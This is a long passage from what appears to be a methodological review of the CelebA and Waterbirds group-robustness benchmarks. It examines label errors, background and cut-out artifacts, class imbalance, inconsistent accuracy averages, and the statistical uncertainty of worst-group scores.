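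Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, estimate that more than 30,000 images, or about 15% of the dataset, have incorrect labels. They work at Cleanlab, which makes tools for finding such mistakes and so may benefit from a high estimate, but theirs is the lower of the two. It may well be too low, because correcting the mouth label alone raised the number of open mouths by 29,990. The total therefore depends heavily on how strictly the checkers define each attribute.

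### What label errors could do to the group of blond men

None of these figures is an error rate for blond men. Wu and colleagues did not audit the blond label, and the estimate from Thyagarajan and colleagues covers all 40 labels together. The best available guide to that rate is calculated rather than measured.

The training set has 68,261 images labelled male. If 4.2% of them show women, about 2,870 are mislabelled. If 24% of those women are blond, the same share as among women in the rest of the training set, then about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men" are women, or about half the group.

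There are several reasons to doubt that the true number is so high:

- The audit found 21 mistakes among 500 images, so the 95% margin of error runs from about 2.8% to 6.3%. With everything else unchanged, that gives between 460 and 1,030 blond women in the group.
- Only 2% of the images labelled male are also labelled blond, so the audit probably included about ten "blond men". The women mistaken for men may have been less often blond than other women.
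- The "male" label differed in only 12 pairs of copies. If 4.2% of the "male" labels were wrong and the mistakes fell on each copy independently, about 180 pairs should have differed. Either the labellers made the same mistake on both copies or the audit's rate is too high.

The test scores also suggest that fewer than half of the 180 "blond men" in the test set are mislabelled blond women. After one pass of ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 25.0% of blond men. Even if all its other mistakes were on blond women, it must have classified at least 62% of them correctly. If half of the "blond men" were such women, the group's score would therefore have been at least 31%, not 25.0%. This makes a figure of one half hard to believe, although the argument fails if the mislabelled women look unusual enough for the network to classify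 their hair as it would a man's.

A wrong blond label could do as much damage as a wrong "male" label. If labellers called 1% of the men without blond hair blond, that would add about 670 images to the blond men group. Blond women mislabelled as men raise the group's score, because networks do well on blond women, while dark-haired men mislabelled as blond lower it, because a network that classifies their hair correctly is marked wrong. The two errors could partly cancel out in the score and still leave the group a poor sample of blond men.

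Label errors can also change which training method looks best. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, tested this by flipping blond labels at random. These are three of their worst-group accuracies on CelebA, in percent:

| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
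| Just Train Twice | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 |
| Their own method | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra copies of the images the first got wrong, which are expected to include many from the rare groups. But a mislabelled image also counts as an error when the first network predicts its true class, so the second network trains on extra copies of mislabelled images too. Oh and colleagues instead copied the images for which the first network's predictions were uncertain. Their result at 20% is much more stable than that of Just Train Twice, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 36 points.

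If 10% of blond labels flip, about 6,690 men without blond hair join the small "blond men" group and about 140 real ones leave, so about 84% of the group is mislabelled. CelebA's real errors surely aren't spread so evenly, so this experiment can't measure how much harm they do. But it does mean that one method could beat another on CelebA because it copes better with bad labels, even if it relies on gender just as much.

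### Checking the labels before using them

Software can help to find mislabelled images, but it has a particular weakness here. Thyagarajan and colleagues train a classifier and score each existing label by the probability the classifier gives it on images it was not trained on. If an image is labelled "blond" and the classifier gives blond a probability of 0.1, the label scores 0.1. They rank images by combining each image's 40 scores, giving the most weight to the lowest, and then review the images at the bottom of the ranking.

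A classifier that relies on gender will give low scores for blond hair to men who really are blond. Their pictures would then appear near the top of the list of suspected labelling mistakes, and deleting the listed pictures without checking them would remove the ones that make the test useful. Software can rank the pictures for checking, but a person has to decide whether each label is wrong.

We can also check the "male" label by comparing pictures of the same person, because CelebA has about twenty of each. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (Liu and Guo, 2018) looked for attributes that changed between pictures of the same person when they shouldn't. If 19 of a person's 20 pictures have the label "male" and one doesn't, that picture is probably mislabelled. This works less well for hair colour, because people dye their hair.

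The check also assumes that CelebA matches each picture to the right person, which it doesn't always do. According to Wu and colleagues, Varkarakis and Corcoran (2020) cleaned the identities and reduced the dataset from 202,599 images to 197,477, and a further look at 100 people found a few more mistakes. These errors could also put the same person in both the training and test sets, which the official split is meant to prevent.

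Anyone who reports a score on blond men can also check the labels by eye. The official validation and test sets contain only 362 pictures of blond men, so two people could sort them all in an afternoon into blond, not blond and unclear, using the last for hair they can't see or can't agree on. A network trained with group DRO scored 88.9% on the 180 test pictures, which means it got about 20 wrong. Without such a check, readers can't tell how many of those 20 were labelling mistakes.

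### What else differs between blond men and blond women

The groups differ in more than gender and hair colour, and any of these other differences could make blond men harder to classify. A low score on blond men therefore would not prove that a network uses gender to predict hair colour, even if the labels were perfect.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe gender as a combination of simpler visual cues, including beards, hairstyles, makeup and the shape of the chin and eyebrows. They therefore expected networks to exploit it less than a simple cue. They also expected its use to be harder to detect with software that sorts heatmaps into groups, since a network might rely on the lips in one picture and the jaw in another.

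For comparison, they made a second CelebA test in which the task is to recognize a smile and the misleading cue is a watermark they added. In one version, a bold watermark appears on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others. The researchers know exactly what the cue is and which images have it, whereas nobody knows this about gender in a photograph.

**Hair length** is probably the most important difference that CelebA doesn't record. Men's hair is usually shorter, so a photograph of a blond man contains less blond hair, and a network that used only hair could still do worse on blond men. Group DRO would probably raise its score on them too, because it would give more weight to pictures with little visible hair, but the improvement wouldn't come from ignoring gender.

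There is some evidence that networks do badly on some blond women as well as on blond men. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) maps images by how similarly a network represents them, then searches the map for clusters where the network does badly. In CelebA's blond class, men formed one such cluster and women playing sports formed another. The "male" label can't explain the second cluster, and the usual four groups don't separate these women from other blond women. Perhaps they had tied their hair back or wore little makeup, or perhaps a sports field was an unusual setting for a blond person in CelebA.

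Hats and baldness cause a different problem. CelebA labels every picture as blond or not blond, even when a hat covers all of the person's hair, and "not blond" is then the obvious choice. If men wear more hats and are more often bald than women, a network can classify many of them correctly without judging their hair. This widens the gap between non-blond and blond men by making the non-blond group easier to classify, without making the blond group harder.

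The boundary between blond and grey or white hair becomes unclear with age. The auditors rejected 17% of the "grey hair" labels, though they didn't report what colour they saw instead. A bright lamp can also make light brown hair look blond. Many of the copied pictures differ in brightness, which may explain some of the 112 pairs in which one copy was labelled blond and the other wasn't.

Makeup is more closely correlated with gender. In the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, lipstick was a good enough stand-in for the "male" label, so we can't tell from the score on blond men whether a network is using lips or jaws.

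Finally, everyone in the dataset is famous. The large gap between the shares of women and men who are blond presumably comes more from hair dye, fashion and who gets photographed than from natural hair colour. So it makes sense to call the link between gender and blond hair spurious, and it may be weaker in photographs of ordinary people.

### What the "male" label records

CelebA's "male" label records how someone looked to a stranger. There is no sign that anyone asked the people in the pictures. One objection is that using the label treats a guess as a fact about a person, and that its two values don't cover people who are neither male nor female. The label will also misclassify people whose appearance doesn't match what the labeller expected of a man or a woman.

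One defence of the gender labels is that the hair-colour task needs only the labeller's guess from appearance. A network is given the same pixels the labeller saw, so if it uses gender as a shortcut, it uses apparent gender. For this purpose, a label based on appearance may even be better than self-reported gender.

That defence is reasonable as long as the conclusion is equally narrow. A worst-group score can support a claim about people who look male to CelebA's labellers, but it doesn't measure how a classifier treats transgender or non-binary people, because the labels don't identify them.

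The same problem affects the 4.2% error rate. The auditors also judged gender from cropped faces, so the figure measures how often two people disagreed with the original labellers. The disputed pictures may show people whose gender is hard to judge by eye, and in those cases the auditors could have been wrong.

### CelebA in fairness tests

Researchers also use CelebA to test whether classifiers treat groups of people differently. In a simple test, a network predicts whether each person is smiling, and the researcher compares its mistakes on men and women. Another test measures *bias amplification*, where a network's predictions link an attribute to a group more strongly than the training data does.

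Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, point out that balancing attributes one at a time can leave combinations of them unbalanced. They divided images of handwritten digits into two groups and turned some corner pixels white. Each white corner was equally common in both groups, but for some pairs of corners, 80% of the images with both corners white belonged to one group. In the network's predictions, that share rose to 92% for one pair and 99% for another. The usual measures, which are calculated for one attribute at a time, showed no amplification.

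The same could happen with hair colour. A researcher could balance the numbers of blond men and women and still leave a link between blond hair and the combination of youth, makeup and earrings. Zhao and colleagues also measured bias amplification on CelebA, with black, blond and brown hair as the groups and 23 other physical attributes. Across their datasets, amplification was larger on average for combinations of attributes than for single attributes, and methods that reduced it for single attributes sometimes increased it for combinations.

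Errors in the labels carry over into such fairness tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), whom Zhao and colleagues cite among the earlier users of CelebA for this purpose, sort the attributes by how consistent their labels are and by whether those labels depend on gender. If labels are inconsistent, a difference between the results for men and women may come from the labellers' mistakes. If labellers apply different standards to men and women, for example when deciding who is "young" or "attractive", a network that copies their labels perfectly will repeat the difference and still be scored as fully accurate.

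The tests by Wu and colleagues give evidence about how consistent the labels are, but not about whether consistency depends on gender, because Wu and colleagues don't report disagreements separately for men and women. Even hair colour is a doubtful way to define groups, since the two annotators in their test disagreed about black hair on 232 of 1,000 images, more than twice as often as about blond hair.

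## Checking the bird labels, cut-outs and backgrounds

Some mistakes in Waterbirds come from CUB's species names, and others were made in sorting those species into two classes and pasting the birds onto new backgrounds.

### Wrong species names in CUB

Probably few of the Mechanical Turk workers who checked CUB's photographs were bird experts. Van Horn and colleagues (2015) had experienced birders check the species labels and found that about 4% were wrong, or roughly 470 in all. That is fairly low compared with the 12.3% that *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports for the wildlife pictures in ImageNet, which is used to pretrain most of these networks and shares some photographs with CUB.

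In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (fine-grained visual categorization, the task of telling similar categories apart), Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) used the corrected names to make a cleaner version called CUB++. They also removed 119 training and 133 test photographs of birds outside the 200 species. Those 252 photographs are a little over half of the estimated mistakes, and the others presumably show one of the 200 species under another's name.

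All ten methods that Anderson and colleagues tested scored 2 to 3 points higher on CUB++. Dropping the 133 test pictures could explain up to two of those points. A network with 88% accuracy on the old test set gets 5,099 of 5,794 pictures right, and if all 133 were among its errors, its accuracy on the remaining 5,661 would be 90.1%. But some of the 133 may have been scored as correct, because a bird from outside the 200 species was probably labelled as a species it resembles, and a good network would choose the same label.

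Better labels don't remove dataset bias. Anderson and colleagues also collected 19,698 pictures of the same 200 species from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. Networks trained on CUB or CUB++ classified only about half of these pictures correctly, when the best published accuracy on CUB was about 90%. Some of the new pictures were poor or showed only nests and eggs, but most contained a recognizable bird.

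Most of the species labelling errors should be harmless in Waterbirds, because a sparrow labelled as the wrong species of sparrow is still a landbird. They matter more for models that predict the exact species, including those that use CUB's attributes, whose labels are even noisier than the species labels.

### Landbirds filed as waterbirds

Sorting the species into two classes introduced a more serious mistake. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labelled "waterbird" and attributed the errors to similar species names. They noticed this while testing a training method that hides the parts of each picture a network relied on, so that the network has to learn from the rest.

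*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a list that suggests which species these are. The list sorts all 200 CUB species by habitat and puts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee under "water", though all three are obviously landbirds. It otherwise follows the Waterbirds classes closely, even counting five kingfishers as landbirds, so it is probably taken from Waterbirds. The names of the three misplaced species all contain "tern", and terns are among the real waterbirds. This fits the explanation about similar names, but the exact cause is unconfirmed.

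CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the three landbird species labeled as waterbirds should account for about 177 pictures. That is 1.5% of the dataset and 6.6% of its 2,663 "waterbirds". About 87 of these pictures should be in the test set, half of them with a forest background. The test group of 642 "waterbirds" on land would then include about 43 landbirds. A network that identified every bird correctly regardless of background would score only about 93% on that group, because its correct answers for those 43 would be counted as errors.

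The best published scores are already close to that figure. Group DRO reached 91.4%, and Chakraborty and colleagues' method reached 92.5%. A network can score above 93% by learning the wrong labels, since the training set should contain about 72 pictures of the same three species. Small differences between methods at this level may therefore be weak evidence of how they use the background.

Anyone can check these estimates using a copy of Waterbirds on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. It lists the species, bird label and background for each image, so a tester can count the pictures of the three species and score a network again without them.

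Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found a second problem in the backgrounds. Some of the Places photographs already had birds in them, so an image labelled "landbird" could show a waterbird as well. They removed these images by hand and released a corrected dataset.

### How much the correction changes the scores

On the corrected dataset, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compared this with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for the original, which suggests that the flaws had cost ERM about 21 points. But the two figures come from different training runs by different people, and results on the original dataset vary a great deal. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, provide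 two more sets of scores. All four papers used a ResNet-50, and the figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Source | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, best settings | Original | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
| Ghosal and Li | Original | 63.2 | 90.7 | 27.5 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Original | 74.9 | 82.2 | 7.3 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Corrected | 80.8 | 89.3 | 8.5 |

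Group DRO's advantage is much smaller on the corrected dataset than in the first two rows, but it is just as small in the third row, which uses the uncorrected dataset. Roder and Schweighofer stopped training at the best average validation accuracy, whereas the first two papers chose models by worst-group accuracy. This difference may affect group DRO's advantage more than the wrong labels do.

A rough calculation supports this. At 60% accuracy, a network classifies 385 of the 642 waterbirds on land correctly. If it got all 43 misfiled birds wrong, removing them would raise its score to 385 of 599, or 64%. The same calculation raises Roder and Schweighofer's 74.9% to about 80%, which is close to the corrected result. Cleaner training labels and the removal of stray birds may also have helped, but the corrections alone seem unlikely to have produced a gain of 21 points.

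Group DRO didn't improve on the corrected data, although its score there has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. To measure the effect of the corrections, someone would have to train the same network with the same settings on both versions, making one correction at a time.

### Showing a network only the bird or only the background

Even with correct labels, a network can misclassify a duck in a forest for reasons other than the forest. It may be bad at recognizing ducks, or the error may come from the way the bird was pasted into the picture. Two simple controls help separate these explanations. The first uses the CUB outline to put the bird on plain grey. If the network still gets the duck wrong, the forest can't be the only cause. The second shows the background without a bird. If the network labels lakes "waterbird" and forests "landbird", it has learned the misleading link between background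 and bird type.

The background-only control does not prove that a network uses the background when a bird is present. A network with two possible answers has to choose one even without a bird, and it may use the background only in that case. A more direct test is to paste the same bird onto both kinds of background and count how often the answer changes. Testers can make these pairs from CUB.

Wang and colleagues used the bird-only control on models that answer questions about pictures. They studied *knowledge editing*, which changes a model's answer to a particular question while leaving its other answers alone. They collected ordinary CUB photographs for which a model gave the wrong habitat, corrected 500 of these answers in sequence, and then tested the model on another photograph of each bird's species. These are the accuracies for three editing methods, in percent:

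| Test photographs | Fine-tuning | LiveEdit | VICE (their own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 60.9 | 84.3 | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 80.6 | 84.9 | 94.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 98.5 | 67.7 | 96.2 |
| Landbirds on land | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.7 |
| All | 85.2 | 83.8 | 93.4 |
| All, background removed | 87.8 | 92.4 | 89.0 |

Removing the background raised LiveEdit's accuracy by 8.6 points, so the background had been causing some of its errors. VICE lost 4.4 points, even though it had the smallest differences between groups. The background may have helped VICE classify the birds, or images without backgrounds may have been too unlike its training images. A lower score on this control is therefore hard to interpret unless the model has also trained on birds without backgrounds.

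Fine-tuning did worst on waterbirds shown on water, the reverse of the usual pattern. The mix of corrections is probably the reason. Of the 125 photographs with water in them, 107 showed landbirds, so the model could have learned that water means "landbird". A tester should therefore count the groups in the training data before deciding which errors would be signs of a shortcut.

The misfiled species may have distorted this experiment too. If a model correctly predicts "land" for a meadowlark, the prediction counts as wrong under Wang and colleagues' labels, so the picture becomes a candidate for correction. The towhee, meadowlark and pewee may make up a good part of the 190 "waterbirds on land" among the corrections.

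### Backgrounds with both land and water

Many photographs of lakes also show the shore. Ghosal and Li give examples of Waterbirds images that have both land and water behind the bird but only one background label. If a landbird stands in front of a lake lined with trees, a network that uses trees to predict "landbird" will classify it correctly, and this will count as a success on the group "landbirds on water". Ambiguous backgrounds can therefore hide some of a network's reliance on the background.

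They also give group DRO misleading information in training. Ghosal and Li's alternative divides an image between groups. If a separate classifier gives the background a 60% chance of being water, the image counts as 0.6 of an image in the water group and 0.4 in the land group. Their method scored 91.0% on the worst group, against 90.7% for ordinary group DRO. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9 points, the two are practically equal, so ambiguous backgrounds don't seem to do much harm in training. (Their method also needed background labels only for the validation images, which is a better argument for it.)

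To check a test set, a person or a scene classifier that had no part in the test can view the backgrounds without the birds and mark which ones are clearly land or clearly water. If the worst-group score falls when only the clear backgrounds are counted, the ambiguous ones were inflating it. The marking rule also needs care. Wang and colleagues had a model label each photograph by whether any water was visible, so a gull against an empty sky counts as being on land.

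### Edges, size and light

No outline follows a bird's edge exactly, so a cut-out can include a thin rim of the original background. A gull photographed at sea might have a blue edge even in a bamboo forest. Unlike the other flaws, this one could make a network look better than it is. The rim correlates with the bird's true class whatever the new background is, so a network that used it would do well on the rare groups without recognizing the birds.

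Trimming a few pixels from the bird's outline exposes this problem, which a plain grey background alone leaves hidden because the rim stays on the bird. If accuracy on grey drops sharply after a trim too small to remove any useful part of the bird, the network was probably using the rim.

Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on new combinations of Waterbirds birds and backgrounds, using coarse outlines made of square patches. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the outlines were too loose and included extra background, but it fell far more when they were too tight. The small effect of extra background is somewhat reassuring. However, that background came from the pasted scenes, not the original CUB photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rims of original background matter.

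Mismatches in size and lighting are easier to judge by eye. A pasted warbler can be as big as a tree, and a pelican can hang in the air between bamboo stems, lit from the wrong side. All four groups contain such pictures, so these mismatches can't easily explain a gap in accuracy between two backgrounds for the same class. They would probably lower accuracy in every group, especially for a network that had never trained on pasted pictures.

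The Background Challenge, a test built from ImageNet pictures by Xiao and colleagues (2020), gives an idea of the cost. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report these accuracies for an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.8% |
| Object with the background removed | 85.6% |
| Object on a random background | 75.6% |

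Moving an object to a suitable new background lowered the score by 6.5 points, though the new background was no more misleading than the old one. A random background lowered it by another 14.2 points. A tester who compared only the first and last rows would attribute the whole 20.7-point drop to the misleading background, even though almost a third of it also occurs with a suitable background.

The same comparison works for birds, using the original photograph of a duck on a lake, the same duck pasted onto another lake, and the duck pasted into a forest. It would be particularly useful for models that classify Waterbirds without any training on it. Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP, which matches pictures to written descriptions, got only 31.5% right in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background and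 did much worse without that instruction. This suggests that the background misled Qwen3-VL. CLIP's low score could also come from the pasting, or from a difference between CLIP and the dataset in which birds count as waterbirds.

### Three landbirds for every waterbird

Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training set. An ordinary network learns this imbalance, so when a bird is hard to classify, the network leans towards "landbird" whatever the background. For waterbirds on land, the imbalance and the background both favour the wrong label, which helps to explain why they are usually the group with the lowest accuracy.

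The imbalance also makes one background more informative than the other. In the training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 in front of forests (3,498 to 56), while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1 in front of water (1,057 to 184). Both ratios would be 19 to 1 if the classes were equal in size and the 95% rule stayed the same.

A network that merely predicts the common class too often will make more mistakes on waterbirds than on landbirds, whether the background is water, land or plain grey. A tester can remove this cause by drawing the two classes equally often in training while keeping the 95:5 split of backgrounds within each. If the network still makes many more mistakes on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, the background is the likely reason.

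Equal sampling from all four groups balances the classes and the backgrounds together, so it can't separate their effects. Some of the large gain that Sagawa and colleagues got from it may have come from training on waterbirds more often.

Background swapping, the method Roder and Schweighofer propose, comes closer to separating the effect of class imbalance from that of the background. It cuts out each training bird, fills the hole in the background, and pastes the birds onto other backgrounds at random. The birds still come from the whole training set, so about 77% remain landbirds, but the background no longer predicts the class. When any bird could appear on any background, worst-group accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 74.9% for ERM. The imbalance therefore does little harm once the background is uninformative. The method also resizes, moves and rotates the birds, which may account for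 part of the improvement.

Roder and Schweighofer then removed both rare groups from training, leaving every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. ERM fell to 33.4% and group DRO to 27.6%, while background swapping still reached 92.2%. Background swapping needs a small number of bird outlines to learn from, and one person marked the birds in 287 images in just over four hours.

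## Computing the scores and their margin of error

Two papers can report average accuracies nine points apart for the same network on the same Waterbirds images, because researchers use different averages. Worst-group accuracy has a simpler definition, but it can depend on fewer than 200 images, so its margin of error is often larger than the differences between the methods being compared.

### Three averages for one network

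Each average starts from the accuracy in every group, acc(*g*), and gives each group a weight *w_g*:

average = sum over *g* of *w_g* × acc(*g*)

For adjusted average accuracy, the weight is the group's share of the training set. For the raw average it is the group's share of the test set, which comes to the same thing as counting the correct answers and dividing by the number of images. The balanced average gives every group the same weight. Here are all three for an imagined Waterbirds network:

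| Group | Accuracy | Adjusted weight | Raw weight | Balanced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.5% | 73.0% | 38.9% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 80.0% | 3.8% | 38.9% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.0% | 22.0% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.6% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Resulting average | | 97.7% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The adjusted average estimates the network's accuracy on new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, so the rare groups barely affect it. If accuracy on landbirds on water fell from 80% to 40%, the adjusted average would drop by 1.5 points and the raw average by 15.6. The failure is easier to see in the raw average, but that average measures accuracy on the test set's artificially balanced mix of groups.

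Sagawa and colleagues report the adjusted average for Waterbirds. Later papers often do the same without saying so, but a reader can sometimes work out which average they used. In their slides on Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues list an ERM network's accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups (99.3%, 73.3%, 96.3% and 72.6%, in the order of the table above) and an average of 97.3%. Averaging the four accuracies with the training weights gives 97.3%, while the raw average would be 85.9%. Chakraborty and colleagues report a mean of 98.1% for an ERM network with a worst-group accuracy of 76.8%. Even with perfect accuracy in the other three groups, that network's raw average could not exceed 97.4%, so the reported mean must also be adjusted.

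Other papers label the average differently. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) calls its average "in-distribution" accuracy, which suggests the adjusted average. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines average accuracy as the raw average, which weights each group by its share of the test data, and defines the balanced average separately.

On CelebA, the adjusted and raw averages hardly differ because the training and test sets have nearly the same mix of groups. For the ERM network in Liu and colleagues' slides, the adjusted average is 95.6% and the raw average 95.5%. The balanced average is only 82.7% because blond men, whose accuracy is 47.2%, make up a quarter of it.

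Group sizes are easy to mix up. *SegDebias* (2025), which proposes a way to remove misleading cues when a model is used, attributes a small loss of average accuracy on CelebA partly to blond women making up 49% of the test set. In fact, women who are not blond make up 49% of the test set, and blond women make up 12%.

The choice of average can decide whether a method seems to cost anything. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) helpfully prints the adjusted and balanced averages side by side. These are two of its results on CelebA, in percent, with what are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs:

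| Method | Adjusted average | Balanced average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.33 ± 0.12 | 81.18 ± 1.60 | 44.89 ± 5.30 |
| Just Train Twice | 87.78 ± 0.73 | 85.04 ± 1.05 | 79.71 ± 2.85 |

By the adjusted average, Just Train Twice loses 7.6 points to ERM. By the balanced average, it gains 3.9.

Relative gains in accuracy can also be mistaken for gains in percentage points. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) reports that blanking out the background of pictures before a compressed CLIP model classified them improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 25.6%. That figure is relative to the starting score, so a model that started at 60% would gain about 15 percentage points.

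### How far chance can move a worst-group score

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind of picture would give a somewhat different score. If a network classifies a share *p* of *n* independent test images correctly, the standard error of that share is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a network that gets 90% of a group right, the intervals are:

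| Test group | Images | One image is worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 180 | 0.56 points | ±4.4 points |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 642 | 0.16 points | ±2.3 points |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 2,255 | 0.04 points | ±1.2 points |

The interval is wider for weaker networks, reaching ±7.3 points at 50% accuracy on blond men. Many papers report improvements much smaller than these margins. Ghosal and Li, for example, list as one of their main findings that their method beat group DRO by 1.3 points on CelebA. If the worst group was the blond men, that improvement amounts to about two photographs.

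Even ±4.4 points is probably too narrow for CelebA, because the formula assumes independent images and many of the 180 may be repeat pictures of the same men. Suppose the 180 pictures showed 60 men, three times each, and a network got either all three pictures of a man right or all three wrong. The test would then contain only 60 independent results, and the interval would be ±7.6 points. The true margin is presumably between these two figures. A tester could count the men using CelebA's identity labels.

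The standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues print beside their scores come from this formula. It gives 2.3 points for group DRO's 88.9% on CelebA, with 180 images, and 1.1 points for its 91.4% on Waterbirds, with 642 images, and both match the printed values. These figures therefore reflect the size of the test set and do not measure how much the score would change if someone trained the network again.

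### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that the accuracy measured in any one group is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over many test sets, and that its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of test images in the group. The lowest of several such estimates is biased downward, however, because picking it favours groups that happened to get difficult pictures.

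If a network's true accuracy is exactly 90% on each of two groups of 642 birds, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.18 points. The lower of the two scores falls, on average, 0.56 standard errors below the true value, so the expected worst-group accuracy is 89.3%. The average shortfall grows to about 1.03 standard errors with four such groups and about 2.3 with 64. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which introduces image datasets with adjustable numbers of groups, similarly argues that worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups grows, especially if the groups are small, even when a method is no worse.

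The bias disappears when one group's accuracy is far below the others'. An ERM network that classifies 47% of blond men and 89% of blond women correctly will have the same worst group on practically any test set. Group DRO and competing methods are designed to equalize accuracy across groups, and the bias is largest when the accuracies are equal. The worst-group score therefore probably understates the advantage of successful methods over ERM by about a point.

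The Waterbirds network in Liu and colleagues' slides scored 72.6% on waterbirds on land and 73.3% on landbirds on water, a difference of 0.7 points with a standard error of about 2.0 points. If the measured accuracies were the true ones, landbirds on water would be the worst group on more than a third of new test sets, and the worst-group score would average 72.1%.

Two papers can both report a worst-group accuracy of 73% for networks that do worst on different groups. The worst group can also differ between training runs in one paper, which makes the mean over runs ambiguous. Suppose a network's two lowest scores are 88% on waterbirds on land and 91% on landbirds on water, and the two scores swap after retraining. The mean of the two worst-group scores is 88%. But if the researcher first averages each group over the runs and then takes the lowest result, the worst-group accuracy is 89.5%.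 Reporting all four group accuracies would remove the ambiguity and take only three more columns.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the wider family of scores that summarize how much a model's performance differs between groups. They showed mathematically and in simulations that the usual scores, such as the difference between the best and worst group, exaggerate the differences, especially when some groups are small. In one real dataset, the differences between groups looked statistically significant until they corrected for this bias.

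Lum and colleagues also warn against a common remedy, the bootstrap, which estimates a margin of error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test set and recalculating the score. Each new sample adds noise to the noise already in the test set, so a minimum across groups calculated this way is biased twice. They found that the resulting intervals miss the true value much too often. For these two tests, it is safer to choose the group in advance (blond men or waterbirds on land) and report an ordinary confidence interval for that group's accuracy.

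### How much a score changes when someone trains again

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images. A starting number called the seed determines these choices, so researchers often train with several seeds and report the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the evidence about this variation on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from papers on other questions, which usually have only three to five runs.

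*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* gives standard deviations over three runs for five training methods. These are presumably for worst-group accuracy, and they range from 0.45 to 1.25 points on Waterbirds and from 1.3 to 4.5 points on CelebA. The average accuracy of the same methods on CelebA varied by less than 0.3 points. The ERM results in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* differ even more, with a spread of 0.12 points on the adjusted average and 5.3 points on the worst group, which is equivalent to nine or ten images of blond men.

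Research on telling similar categories apart has found the same pattern. *Fair Comparison* (2021), whose tests included a bird dataset, found that accuracy on a single class can vary significantly between runs that start from the same pretrained weights. This variation is hidden in the overall accuracy because some classes improve when others get worse.

The length of training also affects the scores. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) found that group DRO's worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds became unstable after about 100 passes through the data.

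A standard deviation calculated from three runs is very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.5 to 6 times the calculated figure. With five runs, it is 0.6 to 2.9 times. A reported standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs therefore does not show that a method is stable.

More runs would fix that, but they would not reduce the error that comes from the test set. Every run is scored on the same 180 blond men, so if those pictures are unusually easy, every run's score will be too high. Suppose ten runs average 90% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the mean due to training is then about 0.5 points. The standard error due to the choice of pictures is up to 2.2 points, depending on how often the runs fail on the same ones. The combined standard error is up to 2.3 points, and training another hundred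 networks would barely change it.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 92.9 ± 0.0 on Waterbirds for its own method and 91.4 ± 1.1 for group DRO. The table's caption describes the figures after the ± sign as standard deviations over five seeds, but the group DRO figures are identical to those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose ± figure reflects the size of the test set. A reader could therefore mistake group DRO's sampling error for variation between seeds and think it less stable than the new method. With 642 birds, the new method's score also has a sampling error of 1.0 points. Its 1.5-point lead is about as large as the standard error of the difference, if we treat the two results as independent.

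Zawish and Davy ran their method with three seeds and point out that the spreads in scores are not comparable across datasets. On CelebA, every seed used the same test images, so the spread reflects only random variation in the software that separates the person from the background. On Waterbirds, each seed also drew a different sample of test images.

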